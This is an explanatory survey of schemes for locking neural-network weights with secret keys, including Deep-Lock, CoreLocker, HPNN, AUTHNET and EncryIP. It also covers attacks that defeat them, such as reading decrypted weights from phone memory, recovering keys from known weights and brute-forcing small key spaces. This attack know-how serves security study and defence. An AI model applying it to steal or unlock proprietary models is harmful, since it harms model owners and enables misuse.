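# Locking neural networks with secret keys, and how authorised misuse, side channels and model stealing defeat the locks

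## What a locked neural network is and who attacks it

A locked neural network gives useful outputs only when someone applies the correct secret key. Without the key, the network still runs, but its answers are wrong, often no better than guesses. Developers want such locks because they now ship trained models to phones, household devices and customers' servers, where whoever controls the machine can copy the model file.

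### One neuron, and why its numbers are worth money

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its smallest unit, the neuron, multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results and one more number, the bias, and passes the sum z through a fixed function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(z, 0), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero.

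A neuron with two inputs might have weights 3 and −2 and a bias of −1. For the inputs 2 and 1, the sum is 3·2 − 2·1 − 1 = 3, and ReLU leaves it at 3. For the inputs 0 and 1, the sum is −3, and ReLU turns it into 0. This output is the neuron's activation. A layer is a row of neurons that take the same inputs, and its activations are the inputs to the next layer. A designer chooses the architecture, which is the number, size and type of the layers. Training then sets the weights and biases, which people in the field usually call "the weights" or "the parameters" collectively. The largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters, or a few trillion.

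Many companies use an architecture published by someone else, so the weights are the part they paid to develop. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, point out that a competitor with a stolen copy can run or adapt it at almost no cost. Besides lost sales, theft creates a security risk. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, add that a leaked model makes it easier to find inputs that fool it, which matters a great deal if the model checks fingerprints on a phone.

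Owners also restrict weights to control how people use them. One concern, in the words of a CBS News headline, is that "Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight". RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* treats theft and misuse of the most capable models as one problem. Irregular's summary, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*, counts 38 distinct ways to attack the weights, by attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to nation-states. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the RAND report.

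### What locking is, and three things it is not

Model locking means changing a network so that it works properly only with the correct secret key, typically a string of random bits. *Deep-Lock* (Alam and Mukhopadhyay, 2020) uses the key to scramble every weight. *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rescales parts of the network and hands out the correcting factors only with a key. In *LLA* (2025), which locks generative models, the key sits in the accelerator chip, so the chip serves as the licence. A locked network isn't always encrypted. *SpanKey* (2026) relies on a secret matrix and explicitly states that it offers no cryptographic guarantee of confidentiality.

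A licence check is a test in the program around the model that lets the model run only if the licence is valid. The model itself is complete, so anyone who deletes the test, or copies the model into another program, has all of it. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) lists a tool called DeMistify, which extracts models from mobile apps and reuses them elsewhere; its reuse rate was 82.73% in a test on 1,511 apps. Song and colleagues build in both a check and a lock, and they don't assume that the check will hold. If an attacker removes the check, the correcting factors are still missing and the model's arithmetic comes out wrong.

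A watermark is a pattern that the owner plants in the weights, or in the model's answers to certain inputs, to prove later where a suspicious copy came from. It does not stop the copy from working. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) calls watermarking passive verification and locking active, because a lock makes the computation depend on a secret. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI on phones, classifies watermarks under accountability, for use after prevention has failed.

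Ordinary disk encryption is harder to tell apart from locking. It makes the model file unreadable, but once a program opens and decrypts the file, the encryption no longer protects the model. *TZ-LLM* (2025) describes apps that encrypt the model file but leave the plain weights in memory, where an attacker can read them. Alam and Mukhopadhyay say that their scheme requires the key at every query, so it never leaves an unlocked model in memory.

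A commenter on *Preventing AI Misuse*, a forum overview of four locking schemes, questioned what the schemes add to encrypting the weights when nobody is using them, since the decrypted weights and the key must both be in an untrusted device's memory at some point. The commenter seems to be right about schemes that decrypt on the user's own unprotected computer, because they shorten the exposure but don't eliminate it. The objection is weaker where the key sits in a chip that the user can't read.

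### From the owner's disk to the answer

*Storage.* A model starts out unlocked on the owner's machines, where staff and intruders can read every weight. Strong encryption makes the file unreadable without the key, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) allows the encrypted weights to be kept in less secure places such as cloud storage. But the unencrypted original may still exist, perhaps in a forgotten backup. And if a cloud account controls the key, an intruder who takes over the administrator's login can simply edit the access policy to give themselves permission to decrypt.

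*Delivery.* The model then travels to the user inside an app, a firmware image or a software container, while the key goes by a separate channel or inside a chip. The recipient, or anyone who copies the file, can unpack it and read the architecture and the stored parameters, though these may still be locked. This is called white-box access. Often the model has had no lock. Of the 46,753 Android apps that Sun and colleagues examined, 1,468 ran machine learning on the phone, and 602 of these (41%) stored their models in plain form.

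The device applies the key when it loads the model, and where it does so matters. A secure enclave (also called a trusted execution environment, or TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose code and data the rest of the machine, including its operating system, is not meant to read. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design, the enclave sends a key server a signed proof of which program it is running. The server checks the proof and returns the key in a form that only this enclave can open.

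Samsung Knox's *Encrypt and execute model* describes a version for apps. A service checks the name, developer key and version of the app that wants the model, gets the decryption key from a protected component, decrypts the model and passes it to the accelerator. If a device decrypts in ordinary memory instead, whoever controls the device can read the unlocked weights. Sun and colleagues report that they got models out of 66% of the apps that did protect them, with tools they themselves call unsophisticated. (A narrower count in the same paper has 18 distinct models, shared among 347 apps.)

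Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that a processor needs full access to a neural network's weights to run it, because they judge homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, too immature for AI at scale. Jain and colleagues describe how a large language model runs on rented hardware. The server copies the weights into the memory of the GPU, the chip that does the arithmetic, once at start-up. The weights stay there unchanged for as long as the service runs, and the GPU reads them again on every pass.

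On shared infrastructure, another customer's virtual machine, another GPU on the same interconnect or a person with a probe on the wiring may be able to reach the weights in GPU memory. Current protected modes on NVIDIA GPUs restrict who may read that memory but don't encrypt its contents. A lock that folds the key into the arithmetic can keep the weights scrambled even while they are in memory, but the key, or something derived from it, then has to pass through the chip's circuits.

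Besides reading memory, an attacker can use a side channel, which is information that leaks from how a computation runs, such as its timing, memory accesses, power use or electromagnetic emissions. For example, a circuit's power use depends on the numbers it is processing, which include weights, so it can leak information about them.

With output access, the user receives a label, a set of probabilities or some text, but no weights, and can query the model as often as the service allows. A working copy that an attacker can query but not open is called an oracle, and the attacker can train an imitation on its answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accuse six China-based companies of doing this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

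### Four attackers

| Attacker | Has | Can see | Wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief with the locked file | The file and perhaps some labelled data, but no key | The architecture and the locked weights | A working model without paying |
| Authorised user who copies | A valid key, or a device containing one | Answers to chosen inputs; also the locked file, if the model runs on the user's own device | A surrogate model, meaning a copy to keep or sell |
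| Authorised user with a forbidden purpose | A valid key, or a device containing one | Answers to chosen inputs | Uses that the owner or the law prohibits |
| Observer of the hardware | Access to the machine, or to a neighbouring one | Timing, memory traffic, power use or emissions; sometimes raw memory | The architecture, the weights or the key |

Designers of locks mostly plan for a thief who steals the model. Alam and Mukhopadhyay assume the thief has everything except the key, including the expertise and computing power to train any network. They also let the thief try a fine-tuning attack, which means retraining the locked model on a small dataset to get it working again. *SpanKey* assumes a similar attacker who can make only a limited number of queries, because someone with unlimited queries might be able to estimate the secret.

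Researchers treat authorised users as less of a threat. Song and colleagues assume that these users may analyse the file out of curiosity or commercial rivalry but won't share their keys. That is a strong assumption about a commercial rival, and it rules out key sharing, the easiest way around the lock. Users with a forbidden purpose rarely appear in this literature. The commenter under *Preventing AI Misuse* also noted that a lock doesn't prevent misuse that is possible with the unmodified weights. For example, a paying customer can generate phishing emails without seeing the weights.

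*LoREnc* (2026) excludes attacks that observe the hardware through physical side channels, as well as direct leaks of the key. This is a reasonable way to limit a paper to one problem, but a buyer of the finished lock still faces both threats. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes observers who can reach only the memory chips and wiring from those who can measure the processor itself. Neither kind necessarily has to be near the machine, since researchers have taken power readings remotely through power-monitoring software. The readings can be quite imprecise, because an AI accelerator performs many multiplications at once and often only their combined effect is visible from outside.

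One person can be several of these attackers. Someone who buys a phone with a locked model on it has the model file, a valid key somewhere inside the device, and physical access to the hardware. Huang and colleagues consider attacks on one's own device practical, but they regard spying on another user's phone while it runs as a much stronger assumption.

### When an attack has succeeded

Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which a model gives the right answer. A locked model should be as accurate as the original with the right key, but its accuracy should fall to chance with a wrong one. Chance is 10% for a classifier with ten equally common categories. Alam and Mukhopadhyay tried 100 random wrong keys on each of their models and found that accuracy fell roughly to chance. The measure of an attack is how much of the lost accuracy it recovers without the key.

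Attacks on the key itself should be measured by how many key bits they recover, but this count can mislead. A blind guess at a 128-bit key gets about 64 bits right, which doesn't help the attacker because they can't tell which ones. An attacker who knows 108 particular bits for certain has only 20 left to find, and a computer can often try the remaining million or so combinations quickly.

Agreement is the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the original give the same answer, right or wrong. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) calls this fidelity and shows why it differs from accuracy. Suppose two models sort ten photographs into cats and dogs. The original gets only the last two wrong, and the surrogate gets only the first wrong. The surrogate is more accurate, 90% against 80%, but the models differ on three photographs,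 so their agreement is 70%. This surrogate would suit a competitor who wants an accurate product, but it is less useful to someone looking for inputs that fool the original, because such inputs carry over more reliably when the two models make the same mistakes.

Accuracy and agreement do not measure whether a copy's weights match the original's. The neuron from before has weights 3 and −2 and bias −1. If the next layer multiplies its activation by 2, the inputs 2 and 1 give 2·3 = 6. In a copy with weights 30 and −20, bias −10 and a multiplier of 0.2, the same inputs give a sum of 30, which ReLU leaves unchanged, so the result is again 0.2·30 = 6. For the inputs 0 and 1, both versions give 0. The two versions give the same result for every input, even though all their stored numbers differ, because ReLU(10z) = 10·ReLU(z).

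Any positive factor works in place of 10, and one can also reorder the neurons within a layer. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that no number of queries can determine the exact weights of a ReLU network. An attacker who sees only the answers can at best obtain a network that behaves identically on every input. Jagielski and colleagues also prove that deciding whether two networks always agree is NP-hard in general, even for someone who can read both sets of weights. In practice, researchers measure agreement on a sample of inputs, and the result depends on which inputs they choose.

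## Encrypting the stored weights

The most direct way to lock a network is to encrypt the weights stored in the model file. The owner trains the network as usual, encrypts the weights with a key and ships the result. This needs no retraining or change to the architecture, so it also works on existing models. Designs differ mainly in how many weights they encrypt. Some encrypt all of them, while others encrypt about twenty per layer.

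### Deep-Lock, one byte at a time

Deep-Lock, the 2020 scheme by Alam and Mukhopadhyay, encrypts every weight. The owner picks a master key. A key schedule, which is a fixed procedure for stretching a short key into a long one, then produces a separate key k for each weight w. In place of w, the model file holds

w′ = Sbox[w ⊕ k]

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which compares two strings of bits and gives 1 wherever they differ. Applying the same XOR twice restores the original. Sbox is a substitution box, a public table that swaps each possible byte for another one. Alam and Mukhopadhyay took both the table and the key schedule from AES, the most widely used standard cipher. (NN-Lock, a later scheme from the same group, keeps this construction.)

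A weight usually takes up four bytes, but this example uses one for simplicity. Programmers write a byte as two base-16 digits, so 0x3A means 3·16 + 10 = 58. Let w be 0x3A and k be 0x5C. Their XOR is 0011 1010 ⊕ 0101 1100 = 0110 0110, or 0x66. The AES table replaces 0x66 with 0x33, which is stored in the file.

To unlock the byte, the device looks up 0x33 in the reversed table, gets 0x66 again, and XORs it with whatever key the user supplied:

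| Key tried | 0x66 ⊕ key | As a whole number |
|---|---|---|
| 0x5C (correct) | 0x3A | 58 |
| 0x5D (one bit wrong) | 0x3B | 59 |
| 0xA1 (seven bits wrong) | 0xC7 | 199 |

In the middle row, one wrong bit in the key gave one wrong bit in the weight, and a network whose weights are all off by so little may well still work. The S-box doesn't prevent this, because unlocking inverts the S-box before applying the key. So the key schedule has to turn a small error in the master key into large errors in the keys for nearly all the weights.

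If the owner skipped the schedule and repeated a 16-byte master key along the file, an attacker could vary one byte at a time and keep whichever value raised the model's accuracy. If each correct byte helped measurably, this would take at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 trials, compared with 2¹²⁸ possible keys.

Alam and Mukhopadhyay tested Deep-Lock on three small image classifiers with 86,166, 180,438 and 1,250,858 parameters. They recognise handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). With the correct key, the networks were as accurate as before. With 100 random wrong keys, accuracy fell to chance, but a random key differs from the correct one in about half its bits, so the test didn't cover keys that were almost correct. Standard AES also expands a 16-byte key to only 176 bytes, and the paper doesn't explain how the key schedule continues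 for a million weights.

Retraining the locked networks on 10% of the original training data left their accuracy at chance. The same attack had raised the accuracy of networks locked with HPNN, which trains the key into the network, to 82.43% on Fashion-MNIST and 78.53% on CIFAR-10. Encryption probably resists the attack better because it gives retraining a much worse starting point. In the usual 32-bit format, scrambling a weight's bytes can turn 0.02 into a number with thirty digits.

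The attacker could instead discard the locked weights and train a new network on the same 10% of the data, which for handwritten digits would give an accuracy far above chance. Alam and Mukhopadhyay don't report this comparison. Their result is good evidence that the locked weights are useless to an attacker, but an attacker with some data could still end up with a usable model.

### What a known weight gives away

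Anyone who knows a weight and can read its locked form can calculate its key. Reversing the table gives InvSbox[w′] = w ⊕ k, and therefore

k = w ⊕ InvSbox[w′]

In the example, InvSbox[0x33] is 0x66, and 0x66 ⊕ 0x3A = 0x5C.

An attacker may already know some of the weights, because many developers adapt a public model instead of training one from scratch. They often leave its early layers unchanged, and anyone can download those weights. If the developer has retrained every layer, the attacker probably knows only the leading bytes of each weight. Huang and colleagues describe an attack that identifies the public model from which an app's model was adapted. It succeeded against 38 of 53 Android apps that used adapted models.

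Whether this matters depends on how the key bytes are related. If they come from a strong generator, a known weight reveals only its own key, which unlocks a weight the attacker already had. The AES key schedule isn't a strong generator. In the 128-bit version, its first 16 bytes are the master key, and anyone who has 16 consecutive later bytes can run the schedule backwards to recover it. If Deep-Lock uses the schedule's output in order, knowing four neighbouring four-byte weights would be enough to unlock the whole network. AES itself doesn't expose these bytes, because it mixes the data with key material over ten or more rounds, while Deep-Lock uses only one.

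Reusing a master key is also dangerous. If the owner locks an updated model with the same key as the old one, an attacker with both files can reverse the public table in each and XOR the results, which cancels the key: (w₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (w₂ ⊕ k) = w₁ ⊕ w₂. If the old model has leaked in unlocked form, the attacker can then unlock the new one. The owner can avoid this by choosing a new master key for each version.

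### Changing only a few weights

Decrypting every weight takes time. Deep-Lock's delay was small for the two smaller networks but noticeably larger for the third. The problem is worse on chips that do arithmetic inside non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. Cai, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Enabling Secure in-Memory Neural Network Computing by Sparse Fast Gradient Encryption*, consider a thief who steals such a chip and reads out its weights. Encrypting and decrypting all 138 million weights of VGG-16, a common image classifier, would be slow and would wear out the memory, whose cells typically survive between a million and ten billion writes. So they looked for the smallest set of weight changes that ruins a network.

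Their method runs training in reverse. Training uses a loss J, a measure of how wrong the network's answers are, and calculates a gradient g for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. If each weight changes by a small amount δ, then

J(after) ≈ J(before) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …

Sparse fast gradient encryption picks the weights with the largest absolute gradients in each layer and moves each one by a fixed amount ε in the direction that raises the loss, the reverse of training. Changing a weight with gradient g adds roughly ε·|g| to the loss. The key lists the positions and directions of the changes, and the chip unlocks the network by undoing them. In ResNet-101, a classifier with 101 layers, 20 changes per layer come to about 2,000 entries of up to 30 bits each, so the key fits in about 7.5 kilobytes.

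Those 2,000 changes cut ResNet-101's accuracy on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, from 77.38% to 0.144%, close to the 0.1% expected from random guessing. Three other networks, with 20 or 30 changes per layer, also fell below 1%. The changes have to be small as well as few, because an attacker can spot a weight far outside the usual range. In the smaller ResNet-18, the altered weights blended in with the rest at ε = 0.1, but many of them stood out at ε = 0.5.

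An attacker could also recalculate the gradients on the locked network and look for the altered weights among those with the largest gradients. When Cai and colleagues tried this, the 1,000 weights with the largest gradients in each layer included on average 14.3% of the altered weights in ResNet-101 and 40.8% in VGG-16. They argue that the search is still hopeless, because there are about 3.4 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 weights out of 1,000. But an attacker may not need the exact set. If repairing a few weights restores a little accuracy, the attacker can use that improvement to help find the others.

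*NNSplitter* (2023) makes the same objection to ranking weights by gradient. It instead uses an optimisation method to choose which weights to alter, and keeps them within the original range of values. *AdvParams* (2021) also adds small, calculated perturbations, and uses their positions and values as the key. Its locked networks lost 80.65 percentage points of accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, 81.16 on CIFAR-10 and 87.91 on GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs.

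### Taking the largest weights out

In *CoreLocker* (2024), Wang, Ma and colleagues object that attackers can detect and remove perturbations. Their scheme replaces important weights in the file with zeros and uses the removed weights as the key. The neuron from the previous section had weights 3 and −2 and a bias of −1, and gave 3 for the inputs 2 and 1. With the weight of 3 replaced by zero, the sum is −3 and the output is 0.

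CoreLocker assumes that large weights matter most. In an ordinary layer, it ranks the weights by absolute value and removes the top ones. Image classifiers mostly use filters, small grids of weights that slide across the picture. For these, CoreLocker adds up the absolute values in each filter and removes the filters with the highest totals. A faster version ranks filters by a scaling factor that many networks already store for each filter. Neither version needs training data, and both leave the first and last layers unchanged.

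Removing 5% in this way reduced the accuracy of ResNet-164, a 164-layer classifier, from 94.71% to chance level (10.01%) on CIFAR-10. Removing a random 5% left it at 85.23%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, accuracy fell from 76.02% to 1.01%, compared with 62.79% after random removal. The method also works on text, where the accuracy of a four-category classifier fell from 87.2% to 25.3%. Smaller removals do less damage, so an owner could sell partial keys.

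Wang and colleagues also try to prove that the damage must be large. For a given layer, let y* be the original network's output and y the locked network's output. They show that the distance between the two satisfies

G ≤ ‖y − y*‖ ≤ G + η

where the upper limit holds only with a certain probability. The term η grows with the depth of the layer and with how strongly each layer can amplify its input. G compares the locked layer's output in two cases: when it receives the locked network's activations, and when it receives the original ones. In other words, G measures only the damage that a layer inherits from earlier layers. The first layer to lose any weights has inherited no damage, so its G is exactly zero, however many weights are gone.

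For later layers, the theorem gives a probability. If N is the largest number of neurons in a layer, D the largest number of weights removed from one layer, and C a limit on their size, then for layer m and any threshold t

P(G ≥ t) ≤ Nᵐ⁻¹(DC)ᵐ / t

This limits how likely a large G is, but an owner needs to know that the damage is very likely to reach some minimum. The bounds don't rule out a G close to zero, although Wang and colleagues call them a guarantee. The evidence that CoreLocker works is the measured accuracy.

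### Retraining what is left

A scheme that alters 20 weights per layer leaves nearly all the trained weights readable in the file. A fine-tuning attack therefore starts very close to a working network, which is the most serious objection to partial encryption. Cai and colleagues report no test of this attack.

Wang and colleagues retrained CoreLocker's CIFAR-10 networks, whose accuracy had fallen to about 10%, on part of the original data. With 5% of the data, the networks regained 15 to 17 percentage points on average. With 10%, they regained 24 to 30 points, reaching 34% to 40%, far below the original 94% or so. Wang and colleagues present this as resilience, but their attack was probably weak, because ordinary training from scratch on 10% of CIFAR-10, or 5,000 pictures, usually gets well past 40%. A better attack might recover much more.

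They also tried pruning, in which the attacker sets suspicious weights to zero. This regained at most about one percentage point, which is unsurprising because CoreLocker's missing weights are already zeros.

*Hardware-Dependent Encryption for AI Models* (2024), from the Austrian research centre SCCH, describes another scheme that encrypts only the most influential weights. SCCH calls fine-tuning a major threat to partially encrypted models. Encrypting every weight, as Deep-Lock does, is slower but leaves the attacker with much less to build on.

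### Keys that only one machine can produce

All of these schemes need somewhere to keep the key. Alam and Mukhopadhyay suggest a trusted platform module, a separate security chip, and assume that an attacker can't read it. SCCH's scheme takes the key from a physical unclonable function (PUF), a hardware part whose response depends on tiny, uncontrollable manufacturing differences. Each PUF gives the same response every time, apart from noise that the device has to correct, and its response differs from that of other PUFs of the same design. The device can therefore regenerate the key whenever the model runs instead of storing it.

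SCCH built a prototype with partner companies for models that control production machines. The model gave the expected results on the intended machine, but a cloned machine's hardware produced a different key, so decryption failed and accuracy dropped sharply.

SCCH compared a one-time pad with a block cipher in counter mode. A one-time pad XORs the data with a random string of the same length. Counter mode encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a standard cipher and uses the results in place of the random string. SCCH judged counter mode safer and slightly slower. Counter mode also avoids Deep-Lock's vulnerability to attacks based on known weights, because nobody can feasibly work back from the cipher's output to its key. SCCH considers such attacks possible but unlikely to succeed.

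Binding a model to a machine is inconvenient, because replacing the part it is bound to means encrypting the model again. Binding also only stops copies from running on other machines, so someone who controls the right machine can still use it to decrypt the model at any time.

### Decrypted weights in memory

As with disk encryption, weights protected by any of these locks must be decrypted before a processor can use them. *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes attackers who wait for the decrypted copy to appear in memory, however many times the developer has encrypted the file.

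Sun and colleagues showed in 2020 how well this worked on Android phones. They analysed 82 apps with protected models, got the machine-learning function running in 29, and recovered models from 18. They report a 66% success rate, but 18 out of 29 is 62%, and the sample is small. Of the 15 recovered models they list, 12 were still intact in memory when the app was about to free that memory. One loan app had encrypted its models individually, bundled them and encrypted the bundle again, but Sun and colleagues still recovered them in plain form. When they contacted the vendors of leaking apps, five replied, and two of those said they had no practical way to protect their models.

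Newer results are more mixed. In a small pilot for *THEMIS* (2025), an earlier method of recovering models from memory failed on nearly half of the encrypted models. Some apps used unfamiliar decryption routines, so the method captured no valid model. In other cases the recovered file lacked the description of inputs and outputs needed to run it, which the researchers worked out by observing the data the app exchanged with the model. Huang and colleagues also conclude in their 2026 survey that custom encryption and unusual software make stealing models from phones far from easy.

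Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite a larger count from 2024, with a figure of 48.81% for models extracted across 210,000 Android apps, but those models came from the app packages, not from memory. Together, the results suggest that unusual software delays an attacker, who can still find the plain weights.

Deep-Lock decrypts the weights at every query, which shortens the time they are exposed. Between queries, memory holds only locked weights, which are useless to an attacker who copies them. But Deep-Lock restores the complete set of weights before the network answers, so whoever controls the device can send a query and read them from memory while it runs. The master key has to be in memory then too, and Alam and Mukhopadhyay tested the scheme as ordinary software on a server processor, with no protected place for the key or the weights.

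Cai and colleagues reduce the exposure further with a chip that decrypts one layer, does its arithmetic and encrypts it again before moving to the next, so an interruption reveals only one layer. For the first layer of ResNet-101, they estimate a delay of one to four microseconds. But every run uses the same key, so an attacker can collect the whole network by interrupting the chip at a different layer each time. To prevent this, the decryption and the arithmetic both have to happen where the person holding the device can't read the results. Even then, the chip's power use during the S-box step can reveal the key.

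## Training the key into the network and recovering it by queries

Some locks use the key to alter the network's calculation rather than to decrypt its weights. The stored weights never change, so someone who copies them from memory during a query gets only what was already in the locked file.

*Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models* (Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava, 2020) introduced the best-known lock of this kind, the Hardware Protected Neural Network (HPNN). The owner posts the locked model on a public sharing platform, where anyone can download it, and customers buy a chip that contains the key.

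### HPNN's secret signs

HPNN selects some neurons from the hidden layers, which are the layers between the input and the final output. Each selected neuron gets one key bit K, either 0 or 1, and calculates

z = (−1)ᴷ(Ax + b)

x stands for the neuron's inputs, A for its weights and b for its bias. The neuron works as usual if K is 0, but if K is 1, the sum changes sign before it reaches ReLU.

If a neuron calculates 0.8x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.1, the inputs 1 and 1 give a sum of 0.4. With K = 0, ReLU outputs 0.4. With K = 1, the sum becomes −0.4 and ReLU outputs 0. The inputs 0 and 1 give a sum of −0.4, so the neuron outputs 0 with K = 0 and 0.4 with K = 1. A wrong key bit therefore makes the neuron output 0 whenever it should be active, and activates it whenever it should output 0.

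The owner picks the key first and holds it fixed while training adjusts the weights and biases. Setting K to 1 for a neuron has the same effect as multiplying its weights and bias by −1, so an owner could get an equivalent lock by training an ordinary network and then reversing the signs of some neurons' weights and biases. A thief who has the locked network lacks only the list of neurons whose signs are reversed.

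The chip has to hide each neuron's inputs and activation as well as the key, because an attacker who could read them could calculate the sum from the public weights and see whether the chip had flipped its sign. All licensed chips need the same sign flips to run the same file, so one leaked key unlocks the model for everybody.

Without the correct key, the accuracy of HPNN networks fell by 73.22 to 80.17 percentage points across the architectures and datasets that Chakraborty and colleagues tested. They also report that HPNN withstands fine-tuning. *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) summarises that result as showing that retraining from a random wrong key takes more computation than training a new model. Alam and Mukhopadhyay, however, brought HPNN networks back to around 80% accuracy by retraining them on 10% of the data. Both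 findings can be true, because the retraining data may account for most of that accuracy.

### Scrambled pictures

A key can also be applied to the input. In *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key*, MaungMaung and Kiya (2021) leave the network's structure unchanged and train it on pictures scrambled with the key. The network then works only for people who scramble their own pictures with the same key.

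They cut each picture into small square blocks and change every block identically. A block of 4 × 4 pixels in three colours contains 48 values between 0 and 255. One method shuffles the 48 values into a secret order. Another picks about half the positions and replaces each value v there with 255 − v, as in a photographic negative. A third encrypts the values at the secret positions. On CIFAR-10, where the unprotected network had an accuracy of 95.45%, the results with 4 × 4 blocks were:

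| Scrambling | Correct key | Random wrong keys | Key found by searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | 92.58% | 20.23% | 25.66% |
| Negatives | 93.41% | 12.67% | 37.44% |
| Encrypted values | 92.29% | 18.38% | 80.97% |
| All three | 90.50% | 10.60% | 11.00% |

Blocks that are too small or too large weaken the lock. With 2 × 2 blocks, the key for negatives has only 12 bits, so an attacker can try all 4,096 keys. With 16 × 16 blocks, the key is long but the lock barely works, since the network scored 88.27% with wrong keys, compared with 92.68% with the correct one.

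The last column of the table shows an attack by someone who has stolen the network and has some labelled pictures. The attacker starts with a random key, swaps two of its entries, keeps the swap if accuracy improves, and repeats this for every pair. The attack worked against encrypted values because they contain almost no information the network can use, so the attacker only has to find which positions are still readable.

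The search was a weaker test for the negatives. Swapping two bits never changes how many ones a key contains, so the search can't reach the correct key unless the random starting key has the right number of ones. Changing one bit at a time would avoid this problem. MaungMaung and Kiya also found that a single wrong bit lowered accuracy by 9.68 percentage points for negatives, a clear signal for an attacker whose key is already nearly correct.

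Retraining with a wrong key and 1,000 pictures brought the network locked with negatives to 47.41% accuracy. With 10,000 pictures, a fifth of the original training set, it reached 87.06%. MaungMaung and Kiya count this as resistance because it's below 93.41%, but they don't report the accuracy of a new network trained on the same pictures. They concede that a thief can adapt a locked network to another task. After retraining on CIFAR-10, a network locked with negatives on CIFAR-100 reached 83.52%, compared with 90.60% for an unlocked one.

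The owner also has to hide the scrambling from customers. The negatives step changes every pixel value v that it inverts, since 255 − v never equals v, so anyone who sees one picture before and after the step can read the whole key from the pixels that changed.

### A pattern that unlocks the network

*Automatically Lock Your Neural Networks When You're Away* (Ren, Wu and colleagues, 2021) presents M-LOCK, a scheme whose key is a small pattern, such as a few bright pixels in the corner of the picture. M-LOCK adds the pattern to half the training pictures and keeps their correct labels, but leaves the other half unmarked and gives them wrong labels. The network learns both halves at once, without changing its architecture.

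In one version, every unmarked picture gets the same label. On CIFAR-10, this network scored 89.47% on marked pictures and 10.20% on unmarked ones, compared with 89.76% for an ordinary network. In another version, each unmarked picture gets the label of the next category in the list, which cut accuracy on unmarked pictures to 1.48%. This is probably a much weaker lock despite the lower score, because accuracy so far below chance means that the answers are wrong in a predictable way. A thief who spots the rule only has to move each answer back by one. Random labels remove the rule, but on traffic signs the network with random labels still got 49.36% of unmarked pictures right.

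Patterns like these are visible, so one authorised picture gives the key away. Cai, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *AUTHNET*, use a less conspicuous key and build the check into neurons that the network hardly uses. The owner chooses a layer in the middle of the network, called the gate layer, and selects the roughly 5% of its neurons with the lowest average activation. The key consists of two patterns, a mask and an offset, which the user applies to each picture:

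keyed picture = mask × picture + offset

The owner adjusts the two patterns until they strongly activate the spare neurons and leave the rest of the gate layer almost unchanged. The owner then retrains the layers after the gate on keyed pictures with correct labels and ordinary pictures with random labels. After retraining, these layers classify pictures correctly only when the spare neurons are active.

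Across six image classifiers, accuracy with the key was about one percentage point below that of the original networks. Without the key, accuracy averaged about 22%. The highest accuracy without the key was 34.84%, for a network with ten categories, which is more than three times chance.

A thief who can read the weights can adjust a mask and an offset until the network answers correctly, as the owner did. With 5% of the training data, this attack raised a locked ResNet-18's accuracy from 21.70% to 71.13%, compared with 92.00% for the original. Cai, Xiang and colleagues stress the remaining gap, and estimate that a thief needs half the training data to get within ten points of the original. But the attack ran for only ten passes over the data, and it shows that the thief doesn't need the owner's key, because any patterns that activate the right neurons will work.

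This weakens their theoretical argument that only a very precise key works. They calculate how much a keyed picture of a digit can change before the network's answer might change too, and get 0.00492 for the locked network and 0.02554 for an ordinary one. The ratio is about five, although they describe it as nearly ten. The calculation also covers only small errors in one particular key, not how many other keys would work.

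### Answers in code

*EncryIP* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) locks the network's output. The owner encrypts the labels of the training pictures, so the network learns to produce encrypted labels. The method uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt with a published key but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt. This version allows many secret keys for one public key, so the owner can give each customer a different secret key and train the network only once.

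The calculations take place in a group, a set of q elements that one can multiply and divide without leaving the set. The public key consists of three elements g₁, g₂ and h. To encrypt a label m, the owner picks a random number r and calculates

u₁ = g₁ʳ, u₂ = g₂ʳ, u₃ = hʳ·m

A secret key is any pair of numbers (a, b) for which g₁ᵃ·g₂ᵇ = h. Its holder computes u₁ᵃ·u₂ᵇ, which equals hʳ, and divides u₃ by it to get m. In one example, the label 7 becomes the numbers 4, 5 and 8. The network represents each number by ten outputs with a one in the matching position, so it has 30 outputs instead of 10.

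With a correct key, a ResNet-18 scored 90.94% on CIFAR-10 and 61.78% on ImageNet, about the same as the unprotected networks (90.30% and 62.31%). With a wrong key, it scored 0.75% and 0.11%.

These figures make the lock look much stronger than it is. Every group element needs its own output, so the group has to be tiny. Mu and colleagues set q to the smallest prime that is at least the number of categories, which is 11 for CIFAR-10. Their security proof relies on a problem that is hard only in very large groups. With q = 11, a thief can set b to 0 and try the 11 possible values of a, one of which must work. For ImageNet's thousand categories, this takes at most 1,009 tries.

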